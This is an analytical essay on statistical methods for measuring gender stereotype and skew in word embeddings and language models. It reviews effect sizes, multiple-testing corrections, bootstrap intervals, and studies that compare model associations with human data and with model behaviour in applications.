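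Dividing a model's average score by its standard deviation between runs can give a misleading effect size. Suppose one model averages 0.10 on the word-sorting test with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Their effect sizes would be 5 and 2, so the model with the weaker stereotype would appear to have the larger effect. Lowering the temperature would raise both effect sizes without changing any association.

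The same issue affects comparisons with people. Abramski and colleagues drop any association that occurs only once, whether it comes from people or a model. But an association that two people share is some evidence of a common stereotype, whereas a model may repeat an association only because its settings allow little variety.

The remedy is to average the runs for each word before testing, and the same applies to the 10,000 random draws in Guo and Caliskan's test. Each word then contributes one data point, and the p-value depends on the number of words.

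### Can averaging hide uncertainty?

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that averaging similarities before testing is a mistake. They mainly criticize the WEAT, which treats a word's average similarity to a set of words as a single data point. They object that this discards information about how many similarities were averaged and how widely they varied. Averages also vary less than the individual similarities, so dividing by the standard deviation of the averages makes an effect look larger.

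To demonstrate this, they simulated unbiased word vectors for two sets of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words, drawing every similarity at random from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. They chose one unusual result with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. A plot of its individual similarities showed no clear pattern. A t-test on the individual similarities to one attribute set gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.061 for the difference between the target sets. For the other attribute set, the difference was not significant.

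They then repeated the simulation 10,000 times and reported that about 38% of the runs had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. That figure cannot be right for the simulation they describe. With eight words in each set and no real difference, d has a standard deviation of about √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5. A value of 1.27 is about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so values at least that extreme should occur in roughly 1% of runs. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the WEAT regularly finds large biases where none exist.

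Longer attribute lists can inflate the effect size d even when the associations are no stronger. Suppose the scores of two word sets really differ by 0.05, and all other variation is random noise of the kind in the simulation. The effect size is then about 1.1 with eight words in each attribute set and about 1.6 with 32, because longer lists average out more noise and shrink the standard deviation. Two values of d are therefore hard to compare if the word lists differ in length.

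Fifty runs of one prompt can be averaged because they measure the same thing and the differences between runs are not of interest. But attribute words such as *she* and *woman* are examples of a wider category, and averaging over them hides how much the result depends on the choice of examples. The WEAT's permutation test has the same limitation. It shuffles the target words but keeps the attribute words fixed, so it can't show whether other attribute words would give the same result.

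Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical Bayesian model that uses the individual similarities to estimate an average for each target word and for the whole set at the same time. It separates four kinds of attribute word: those in the stereotype of the target's own group, those in the stereotype of another group, neutral words about people, and other neutral words. When they applied the model to published word lists on gender, race and religion, they found wide intervals and mostly small differences between the kinds. They concluded that lists this short usually provide no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

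Their model allows for peculiarities of each target word but not of each attribute word, although every attribute word appears with many targets. It therefore counts an odd attribute word many times, much as the Wilcoxon test does with *nurturing*. A model with separate effects for both lists, like the equation in the previous part, would avoid both problems.

Cohen and Kincaid also use a hierarchical model. It allows some words to be harder than others overall, but assumes that switching the categories has the same effect, on the log-odds scale, for every word. If the switch causes errors on *salary* but not on *office*, the published intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about career words in general.

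### Many tests at once

A study that runs many tests will find some significant results by chance. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* compares three kinds of network (built from free associations, definitions and categories) for people and two models. With four topics and two word sets, this gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 effects. If none of the networks contained a stereotype, about 3.6 of the 72 tests would be significant at the 0.05 level on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 97%.

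The article relies more on the pattern of effect sizes than on individual p-values, but chance affects that pattern too. It reports that the models' effects differ drastically between topics and infers that their stereotypes are "random and unstable". Two of the topics have only 18 words per set. With 18 independent words and no stereotype, r would fall between about −0.46 and 0.46 in 95% of cases, so short lists may explain some of the differences between topics. The human networks showed a steadier pattern with the same lists, which suggests that list length isn't the whole explanation. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to tell how much list length contributes.

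The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 72 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0007. This limits the chance of even one false alarm but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 0.05 × position / number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its threshold, and every smaller one, counts as significant.

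Among the eight gender effects with n = 25, Haiku's male effect has the fifth-smallest p-value, about 0.039. This is above the limit for that rank, 0.05 × 5/8 = 0.031, so only the four strongest effects remain significant.

In very large studies, almost every effect is statistically significant, even if it is tiny. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, looked for links between characters' attributes in 723,392 stories written by language models. It applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and then kept only the pairs of attributes with a medium or large effect. With a sample that big, filtering by effect size is more useful than the correction.

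### Significant in one model but not in another

Two models don't necessarily differ just because one has a significant stereotype and the other doesn't. In the table of gender effects, with n = 25, Haiku's male effect (0.412) is significant and Mistral's (0.200) is not. But each effect has a standard error of roughly 1/√25 = 0.2, so if the errors are independent, the difference of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.28 and could easily arise by chance.

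In Cohen and Kincaid's results on gender and career, the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002 to 0.049) excludes zero, while the one for GPT-5 (−0.003 to 0.017) includes it. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the results don't establish that Gemini has more interference than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4's interval (0.026 to 0.173) lies entirely above GPT-5's, which is good evidence of a difference on these words.

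Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are the same, because intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant, especially if both models were tested on the same words. The tester has to calculate an interval for the difference. Cohen and Kincaid could do this without new data, since they fitted one statistical model to the data from all three chat models.

Abramski and colleagues rank people and the three models by effect size but do not test the differences between them. The gap between people and Mistral is large, but the gap between people and Haiku on female traits (0.686 against 0.669) is too small to support any conclusion.

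### A procedure for reporting results

The bootstrap is a practical way to get the missing intervals. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The unit of resampling must be the word. Similarly, *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients, resampled whole questions 5,000 times, keeping the models' answers to each question together. The rstatix function offers bootstrap intervals but has no setting for grouping several differences under one word, so a tester with crossed data has to code that step.

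For a test with 25 stereotype words and five gender pairs, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before running the test, write down the main comparison and its expected direction. Treat everything else as exploratory, and correct for the number of tests.
2. Average repeated runs, so that each combination of stereotype word and gender pair has one difference.
3. Report the average difference in its original units next to the standardised effect. State the formula, the number of words and the number of gender pairs. For a Wilcoxon test, give the rank-biserial correlation as well as r.
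4. Draw 25 words at random with replacement, keeping all five differences for each word, and recalculate the effect. Repeat this at least 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. With only eight words it will probably be too narrow, because so few words can't represent the full variety.
5. Recalculate the effect five times, leaving out a different gender pair each time. If the result depends on *masculine* and *feminine*, for example, say so.
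6. To compare two models, use the same randomly drawn words for both and subtract one effect from the other in every draw. Report the interval for this difference.
7. Put a set of neutral words through the same steps, and publish the differences for every word so that others can check the calculation.

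## Scoring female and male stereotypes separately

Most tests combine a score for the female set with a score for the male set, and the total can hide a large difference between them. In this invented example, each set's score is the average strength of its stereotype-consistent pairs minus that of its inconsistent pairs:

| Model | Female set | Male set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
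| B | −0.05 | +0.25 | 0.20 |

Models A and B have the same total stereotype score, but their associations differ. Model A links words like *nurse* more strongly with women and words like *engineer* more strongly with men, by the same amount. Model B links both kinds of word more strongly with men. If these associations affected hiring recommendations, model A would favour women for nursing jobs, while model B would slightly favour men even for nursing jobs.

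### Stereotype and skew

Call the score for the female set F and the score for the male set M. Two simple formulas separate the stereotype from the skew:

stereotype = (F + M) / 2

skew toward men = (M − F) / 2

The first is the shared subtraction described in the first section. Both models have a stereotype score of 0.10, but model A has a skew of 0 and model B has a skew of 0.15.

These formulas only rearrange F and M, so there are two ways to describe model B. It may have a strong stereotype about men and none about women, or it may have the same stereotypes as model A plus a lean of 0.15 toward men in every word. Neutral words can help decide between the two. If *river* and *Tuesday* also lean 0.15 toward men, the second description fits, and subtracting that lean gives model A's scores. If they don't lean either way, the first description is better. In the cosmetics store experiment,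 this kind of adjustment removed most of the apparent asymmetry in LLaMA 3.2 3B.

De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between stereotype and skew in *Stereotype and Skew*. They gave BERT and similar models sentences with two jobs and a missing pronoun, such as "The physician hired the secretary because ___ was overwhelmed with clients", and recorded whether *he* or *she* was more likely. They point out that if a model always chose *he*, it would show no stereotype, since it would treat every job alike, but it would still be heavily biased.

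Most of the models favoured male pronouns, and those with more skew tended to show less stereotype. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues suggest a trade-off between skew and stereotype. Part of this trade-off may come from the scoring, which counts only the likelier pronoun. Suppose a model gives *he* a probability of 0.9 for a doctor and 0.6 for a receptionist. It chooses *he* both times, so its measured stereotype is zero. If a correction lowers the log odds of *he* by 1.3 in both cases, the probabilities become about 0.71 and 0.29. The model now chooses *he* for the doctor and *she* for the receptionist, so its measured stereotype rises to the maximum, although the gap in log odds hasn't changed. The team's own correction reduced skew but increased stereotype. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring the probabilities instead of the chosen pronouns.

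### Why the WEAT misses skew

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, proved that the WEAT can give a score of zero when all the words lean the same way. Their proof takes one word from each set and makes both lean equally toward men. The difference between the sets is then zero, but so is the standard deviation. This makes the effect size 0/0, which the paper notes is undefined.

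A version with four words avoids the problem. Schröder and colleagues use it to prove a related theorem, and again in a later paper, *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (2024). Suppose the career words *office* and *salary* lean toward men by 0.08 and 0.04, and the family words *home* and *wedding* also lean toward men by 0.08 and 0.04. Both sets average 0.06, and the standard deviation is 0.02, so

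d = (0.06 − 0.06) / 0.02 = 0

Adding the same amount to every word's score raises both averages equally and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so a uniform skew of any size has no effect on d.

Their alternative, Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings (SAME), starts from the same association score for each word, s(w, A, B), and rescales it:

b(w) = s(w, A, B) / |a − b|

Here a is the average of the male gender words' vectors and b is the average of the female ones, with each vector first scaled to length 1. The division keeps b(w) between −1 and 1 in any model. The overall score is the average absolute value of b(w). The skew is the average of b(w) with its sign kept, and the stereotype is the standard deviation of b(w).

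The example from the section on word vectors had scores of 0.08, 0.04, −0.02 and −0.10. Leaving out the rescaling, which doesn't affect the comparison, the two examples give:

| Example | Overall | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career words lean male, family words lean female | 0.06 | 0 | 0.068 |
| All four words lean male | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The overall score is the same for both, so it needs the other two columns next to it.

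The standard deviation has a weakness as a measure of stereotypes because it ignores which words people conventionally associate with women. It could be just as high if *wedding* leaned toward men and *office* toward women. To find out whether a model follows the convention, a tester still has to compare the female set with the male set. The printed formula also isn't actually a standard deviation, because it divides by the number of words outside the square root instead of inside, which makes the result shrink as the list gets longer.

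To test the scores, the team trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences about 258 jobs, varying how often the pronoun was male. They then compared each score with the probabilities the models gave to male and female pronouns. Only the new skew score was significantly related to the models' average preference for one gender, and it explained only about 21% of the variation. Testers who can read a model's probabilities should therefore use them to measure skew.

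### Associations, definitions and categories

*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (April 2026) draws on a theory that people think in two ways, one fast and associative (System 1) and one slow and deliberate (System 2). System 2 can keep stereotypes in check. The study represents System 1 with free association networks and System 2 with two other kinds of network. In one of the networks, the female and male sets both lean toward men.

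In a definitions network, each word links to the words in its definition, so *doctor* might link to *person*, *licensed* and *medicine*. In a category network, *doctor* links to its synonyms, its opposites, broader terms, and narrower terms such as *neurologist*. The researchers ran the 172-word list through all three kinds of network for people, Mistral and Llama3.

For all four topics, stereotypes in the human networks were strongest in the associations and much weaker in the definitions and categories. Mistral and Llama3 showed no consistent pattern. The researchers conclude that certain kinds of structured knowledge help regulate bias in people but not in language models.

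The data don't support such a broad conclusion. The "human" definitions and categories come from WordNet, a reference work, while the associations come from thousands of volunteers. Someone defining *nurse* for a dictionary has good reason to leave gender out, whatever they associate with the word. The drop in stereotypes may therefore reflect how people write reference works. Asking volunteers to define the words would allow a fairer comparison.

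Another problem is that the models' category networks resemble their association networks. When the researchers asked for the opposite of *chair*, which has none, the models were likely to answer with an association such as *table*. In both models, the two networks overlapped so much that merging them lost little information, so stereotypes are unlikely to fall sharply from one to the other.

In the human category network, the effects were negative for the female sets and weakly positive for the male sets. On average, *nurse* and *laundry* leaned toward men, as did *doctor* and *business*. The researchers suggest that this results from male defaults in WordNet. *Man* can also mean humanity, so its node may receive links unrelated to male people.

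The double meaning of *man* is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it. It applies most directly to *man*, which is only one of the five male primes, since *father* and *boy* don't mean humanity. One pair could still have a noticeable effect on the score. A set of 25 words, for example, gives 125 differences. If the 25 differences between *woman* and *man* were the largest and all leaned toward men, while the other 100 were evenly balanced, the effect size would be about 0.31 toward men. Rerunning the test without *woman* and *man* would be a simple check. If the female sets still leaned toward men, the double meaning couldn't be the main cause.

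In Llama3's definitions network, the direction of the lean depends on the topic. The article reports that the female professions followed the stereotype and the male professions went against it, which means that both leaned toward women. It reports the opposite for traits, which means that both sets leaned toward men. But the article summarizes these results as all professions leaning toward men and all traits toward women, on average. That summary sentence appears to have the genders reversed, so anyone citing the result should first check the signs against the article's charts or ask the researchers for the data.

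Whichever direction is right, a single skew score for all four topics would be misleading here because skews in opposite directions partly cancel out. Skew, like stereotypes, needs a separate score for each topic.

Llama3's association network also had a lopsided result in the earlier study of four networks, with a much larger effect for male traits than for female ones. If each set provides only 25 independent words, the difference of 0.57 is barely significant at the 0.05 level. But this was the most lopsided of the four networks, and picking the most extreme of several results makes a chance finding more likely. In Mistral's and Haiku's networks, the female effect was larger. The result is worth checking in a new network, but it's weak evidence that Llama3 has stronger stereotypes about men than about women.

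### Abstract words lean male

A set of words can also lean toward one gender for reasons largely unrelated to stereotypes about jobs or traits. In November 2026, Guilbeault and Desikan reported that abstract terms tend to lean toward men. They used about 40,000 words and 63,000 phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They measured each term's gender by comparing its vector with a direction that runs from female words to male ones.

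In all 12 models, more concrete terms tended to be less male, with an average correlation of −0.174. The most female tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most male tenth. For single words, which most stereotype tests use, the average correlation was only −0.085, and it was almost the same after controlling for frequency, pleasantness, part of speech and other properties of the words.

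All 12 models are embedding models or older language models such as BERT and GPT-2, but the free associations extend the finding to chat models. Guilbeault and Desikan scored the gender of the words that people and three chat models gave in response to about 10,500 cues. Averaged over 12 methods of scoring gender, the correlation between a cue's concreteness and the maleness of the responses was −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama3, −0.18 for Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral. One of the 12 methods gave small correlations in the opposite direction for the chat models.

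This tendency can make a model's stereotypes about women and men look unequal. Suppose the true score is 0.10 for each set, and every abstract word leans an extra 0.05 toward men:

| Female set | Male set | Female score | Male score | Stereotype | Skew toward men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Concrete | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Abstract | Abstract | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Concrete | Abstract | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.025 |

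If both sets are abstract, the male stereotype looks three times as strong as the female one. If only the male set is abstract, the overall stereotype looks stronger than it is. The art and science words in the 172-word list are closest to the last case. Neutral control words correct for the lean only if they are about as abstract as the words being tested.

Abstractness probably has a small effect in most tests of single words. With a correlation of −0.085, a word two standard deviations more abstract than another would lean about 0.17 standard deviations more toward men. Part of speech made a larger difference. Compared with nouns for things, verbs leaned 0.29 standard deviations more toward men, and adverbs 0.33. Adjectives were abstract but didn't lean toward men, so abstractness is a poor explanation for a skew in a list of mostly trait adjectives.

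### Ten models and twenty pairs of phrases

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on asymmetry in chat models. It reused 20 pairs of phrases from a 2024 study of OpenAI's models. The phrases imitate a young child's writing, including spelling mistakes. One pair contrasts "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" with a sentence about a Superman action figure. Each model was asked to imagine the writer of each phrase and give a name, age and gender, ten times per phrase, for a total of 400 prompts per model.

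They coded a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5. Their index is the average distance between the answer and the stereotype. For feminine phrases, an index of 0 means that the model's answer was always a girl, and 1 means that it was always a boy. For masculine phrases, 0 means always a boy and 1 means always a girl. In the table below, the two columns before the p-value are calculated from the index and show how strongly each model followed the stereotype and how often its answer was a girl overall. The stereotype score uses the same scale as the LLM Word Association Test, with a maximum of 1. The p-values come from t-tests of the difference between the feminine and masculine indices.

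| Model | Index, feminine phrases | Index, masculine phrases | Stereotype score | Share of girls | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 0.68 | 35% | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 0.65 | 36% | 0.008 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 38% | 0.008 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.71 | 49% | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.81 | 50% | 0.937 |
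| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.77 | 50% | 0.956 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.84 | 51% | 0.871 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.64 | 52% | 0.600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 0.66 | 61% | 0.034 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 0.45 | 62% | 0.001 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never gave a masculine phrase to a girl but gave nearly a third of the feminine phrases to boys. Mistral Small 4 gave 39% of the masculine phrases to girls and 16% of the feminine ones to boys. The difference between the two indices measures skew, which is toward boys for Gemini and toward girls for Mistral.

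Five models showed no significant asymmetry, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but GPT-5.5 still followed the stereotype in about 90% of its answers and Claude Fable 5 in about 88%. Mistral had one of the largest asymmetries and the lowest stereotype score.

Bolzoni and Capraro didn't correct for running ten tests. With Bonferroni's correction, a result needs a p-value below 0.005, and only Gemini and Mistral pass with the t-tests. With rank tests, which suit these uneven data better, Qwen3.6 also passes (p = 0.002). Under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, four of the five asymmetries remain significant with the t-tests, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and all five do with the rank tests.

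The result also depends on the word list, because three of the 20 pairs are controls that state the writer's gender, such as "I am a clever girl". The index counts a correct answer to these as stereotyped, although it only shows that the model understood the sentence. A model that got the controls right and guessed at random on the other 17 pairs would therefore get a stereotype score of 0.15. Without the controls, Mistral's p-value rises to 0.007, which is no longer significant after Bonferroni correction. The asymmetries of Gemini and Mistral are probably real for phrases like these, but 17 pairs are too few to establish how the models treat other topics.

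### What could cause an asymmetry

*Word choice* can push both sets in the same direction, through the words' pleasantness as well as their abstractness. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) measured how traits in a prompt changed the gender balance of characters. In negative and neutral prompts, male traits produced more male characters. In positive prompts, all models but one shifted toward female characters even when the traits were strongly male. A test with mostly pleasant words could therefore make female stereotypes look stronger than male ones. But word choice alone can't explain the differences between Gemini and Mistral, because both models received the same phrases.

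Another possibility is a *male default*, the habit of treating a person as a man unless something suggests otherwise. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models' direct answers about who does various household tasks with the stories they wrote about those tasks in local languages. The stories were more male than the direct answers in 117 of 176 comparisons. The largest shifts were for tasks like cooking, where the direct answers leaned strongly toward women. Some tasks where the direct answers leaned strongly toward men shifted toward women. This suggests that the stories followed the stereotypes less closely, as well as leaning male overall.

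However, models writing stories in English can favor female characters. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write story openings about people in 106 jobs, with 75 stories per job. In 35 of the jobs, at least 80% of the main characters were women, while men reached that share in only five. Yet the order of the jobs, from most female to most male, resembled people's ratings of how masculine each job is. For every model, it matched those ratings better than it matched the shares of women and men in the US workforce. A male default can't fully explain the behavior of models that strongly favor female characters but also follow conventional stereotypes.

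Training text is a likely source of skew, especially in older models. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues blame the imbalance in BERT's training text, noting that only 15.5% of the biographies on English Wikipedia were of women. They also trained BERT further on a set of sentences and on an expanded set that added a gender-swapped copy of each one. The model trained on the expanded set had less skew and less stereotype. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and the model changed with it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the skew in today's chat models comes from their training text, which most companies don't release.

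Companies also train chat models to give answers that people prefer, and this *alignment training* may overcorrect for a male skew. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* favours this explanation because GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, made 82% of its main characters male, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly wrote about women. But GPT-2 XL is much older and smaller than the other two and learned from different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment training.

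Comparing a base model with its own chat version is more informative. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), the signal for jobs stereotyped as female faded in a vision-language model's later layers, while the signal for jobs stereotyped as male persisted. The base version already had this asymmetry, and chat training strengthened it. When the model received only the job names, without images, the female signal grew stronger toward the output. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) found that in written responses to conflicts, chat training often increased punitive language about men while keeping a more therapeutic tone toward women. The effect of chat training therefore seems to depend on the task, and it can strengthen an existing asymmetry.

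The results of Bolzoni and Capraro also suggest that a model doesn't have one general bias that appears in every test. GPT-5.5 showed no asymmetry on the children's phrases. But when asked whether it was acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, it gave an average rating of 6.10 out of 7 for a male victim and 1.04 for a female victim. To find out what causes an asymmetry in a stereotype test, researchers would have to run that test on the base and chat versions of the same model, with words matched for abstractness and pleasantness. Only the developers can do this for closed models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

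## Checking scores against human data and model behaviour

An association score can have a sound formula and a narrow interval and still be of little use. A tester also needs to check its reliability and validity. A score is reliable if it comes out about the same each time the test is repeated. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same stereotype, and predictive validity if it predicts what the model does in use.

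### Does the score repeat?

Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues report in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* that the Implicit Association Test has an internal consistency between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Internal consistency measures how well different parts of one session agree. The test's test-retest reliability, or how well the same people's scores agree when they take it again later, is lower.

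Language model scores need a more demanding check than repeating the same prompt, such as changing the wording, the stereotype words or, for word vectors, the random starting point of training. All of these changed scores in earlier sections.

Low reliability also weakens any correlation between the score and something else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the other measure)

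Suppose a stereotype score and a model's hiring decisions truly correlate at 0.5. If the score has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of hiring decisions has a reliability of 0.8, the measured correlation will be only about 0.32. Measurement noise may therefore partly explain why the correlations in the studies below are weak.

### Agreement with other tests

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared tests that use word vectors or probabilities to assess BERT-type models. Many of the tests were incompatible with one another, and changing the template or the way of extracting vectors was enough to cause a disagreement. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found poor agreement between the two sentence-pair tests they compared until they balanced the topics.

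When two tests disagree, either may be wrong, or both may be right about different stereotypes. Agreement is weak evidence that the tests are right if they share a word list, because any faults in the list affect both. Comparisons are most informative when the tests measure the same stereotype with different words and different methods.

### Human response times

Porshnev and colleagues made the largest comparison of language models with human results on the gender and career test. They used response times from 802,070 people in the United States and Britain who took the test online between 2005 and 2021. For each pair of a stimulus word, such as *Rebecca*, and a category word, such as *career*, they compared people's average response time with the distance between the two words in a model. They expected people to respond faster when the words were closer together in the model.

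They started with a regression that predicted response times from the country and from each word's frequency and length. Then they added the distances from one model variant at a time and checked whether the prediction improved. The 675 variants came from 25 models in four families. N-gram models count how often words occur next to or near each other, count models turn such counts into vectors, word2vec learns vectors by predicting words, and the large language models were versions of Llama and Mistral.

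| Family | Average correlation | Best correlation | Best improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 0.459 | 0.659 | 27.5 |
| Count models | 0.216 | 0.535 | 19.6 |
| Word2vec | 0.208 | 0.597 | 28.4 |
| N-gram models | 0.177 | 0.491 | 9.8 |

The last column shows the change in the Bayesian information criterion, a measure that rewards accurate predictions and penalises extra variables. A change above 10 is strong evidence. About 48% of the variants significantly improved the prediction.

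Llama 2 7B had the highest correlation, but a small word2vec model trained on 200 million words of British television subtitles had the best fit. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the ends of two vectors, had an average correlation of 0.269, compared with 0.223 for cosine distance. Unlike cosine distance, Euclidean distance depends on vector length.

The table does not show the direction of the correlations, which for the large language models and GloVe was consistently the opposite of what was expected. People responded faster to pairs that these models placed farther apart. Porshnev and colleagues considered whether alignment training had caused the reversal, but GloVe has had no such training. They also point out that people respond faster to names than to ordinary nouns, and the large language models separate names from nouns sharply. However, they report smaller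 distances for names, which should push the correlation in the expected direction, so the reversal is still unexplained.

A model can match human response times well for reasons unrelated to gender, such as the difference between names and nouns. A closer check of the stereotype itself would measure how much people slow down on each word when the categories are switched, then correlate those slowdowns with the model's difference between the same two pairings. Anything that affects both pairings equally, including whether the word is a name, would then cancel out.

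Porshnev and colleagues also split the participants into two halves, and the models' results for the two halves correlated above 0.99. This is expected, because with about 400,000 people in each half, the average response times hardly differ between them. Both halves saw the same short list of words, and another list could produce a different ranking of models.

### Gender labels for German nouns

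In *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics*, Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025) compared how people and models judged 116 German noun phrases for people, such as the words for *movie star* and *temporary staff*. People and models labelled each phrase as a male person, a female person or neither, then rated the strength of any gender association from 1 to 5. Each of the 132 participants saw a quarter of the list, which gave 33 answers per phrase. Each model also answered 33 times per phrase.

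The table shows how many phrases got each label most often:

| Most frequent label | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 39 | 31 | 36 | 111 |
| Female | 11 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| Neither | 65 | 69 | 67 | 0 |
| Tied | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and the larger Llama model came close to the human totals. GPT-4o also matched human answers most closely on individual phrases. The smaller Llama model called almost everything male and never answered "neither", which suggests it handled the task badly.

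The answers to individual phrases were much less alike. Lang and colleagues measured agreement as the share of answer pairs that match. If 22 people say "male" and 11 say "neither", for example, the agreement is (22 × 21 + 11 × 10) / (33 × 32) = 0.54. People agreed perfectly on only two phrases, the words for *gangster* and *living being*, while each model gave the same answer all 33 times for most phrases. The researchers had set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

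Repeating a prompt can approximate the majority opinion in a population but not the range of opinion. A reliable score can also be invalid. Llama 3.1 8B's label varied for only one of the 116 phrases, but its labels were the furthest from the human answers.

The "neither" option is useful here because it was people's most common answer for 56% of the phrases. A test that forced them to pick a gender would have hidden this.

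### Predicting behaviour in older models

A score that agrees with human data may not predict a model's behaviour. Much of the research on this question compares intrinsic measures with extrinsic ones. An intrinsic measure, such as the WEAT, uses a model's vectors or word probabilities. An extrinsic measure tests an application built on the model, such as a program that filters abusive posts.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained word vectors with word2vec and fastText. They measured the vectors' gender bias with the WEAT, built applications that used the vectors, and measured how much better each application worked for one group than for another. Then they altered the training text or the vectors to strengthen or weaken the stereotypes, and repeated the measurements.

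One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its bias was the gap in performance between sentences where the pronoun fits a job's gender stereotype and sentences where it doesn't. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

No relationship between WEAT scores and the application's bias held across all conditions. In coreference resolution, the two had a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings were word2vec, but no significant correlation when they were fastText. There was no overall relationship in English hate speech detection, and no positive correlation in any condition for gender bias in Spanish.

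Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, extended the question to 19 models such as BERT and GPT-2. They calculated how much each measure varied between groups, such as women and men, and correlated the results across models. For gender, the correlations were:

| Intrinsic measure | Toxicity detection | Hate speech detection | Toxicity of generated text | Sentiment of generated text |
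|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAT | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Kurita's probability score | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.28 | 0.54 |
| CEAT with toxic words | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.91 | −0.46 |

The standard CEAT compares pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic words, the test's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Its correlation with sentiment, which is more closely related to pleasantness, got worse. StereoSet scores had a correlation of −0.32 with stereotypes in generated text.

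With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and the threshold is higher for the tests of generated text, which used fewer models. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate relationship, but its results do show that testers can't assume the relationship is strong.

In their 2022 paper *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues tested an intervention rather than a correlation. They reduced the bias inside a pre-trained model, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for two classification tasks. Reducing the internal bias did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifiers. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the discrimination better.

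*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports the more encouraging result that a model trained to be less biased on one or more tasks can remain less biased after fine-tuning on another. The experiments covered four tasks, including coreference resolution and predicting people's occupations from short biographies. Training against bias on an actual task may carry over better than lowering an association score.

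All these models are old, and developers usually fine-tuned them before use. People mostly use chat models through prompts, so the model a tester measures is closer to the one people use. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, found that intrinsic and extrinsic scores correlate more strongly when researchers reduce bias through the prompt than when they do so by fine-tuning. The gap between the two kinds of score may therefore be smaller for chat models than the older results suggest.

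### Matching the score to the task

The WEAT's career, mathematics and science word lists have little to do with whether a filter catches abuse of women as often as abuse of men. A weak correlation between WEAT scores and the difference in the filter's detection rates may only reflect this mismatch.

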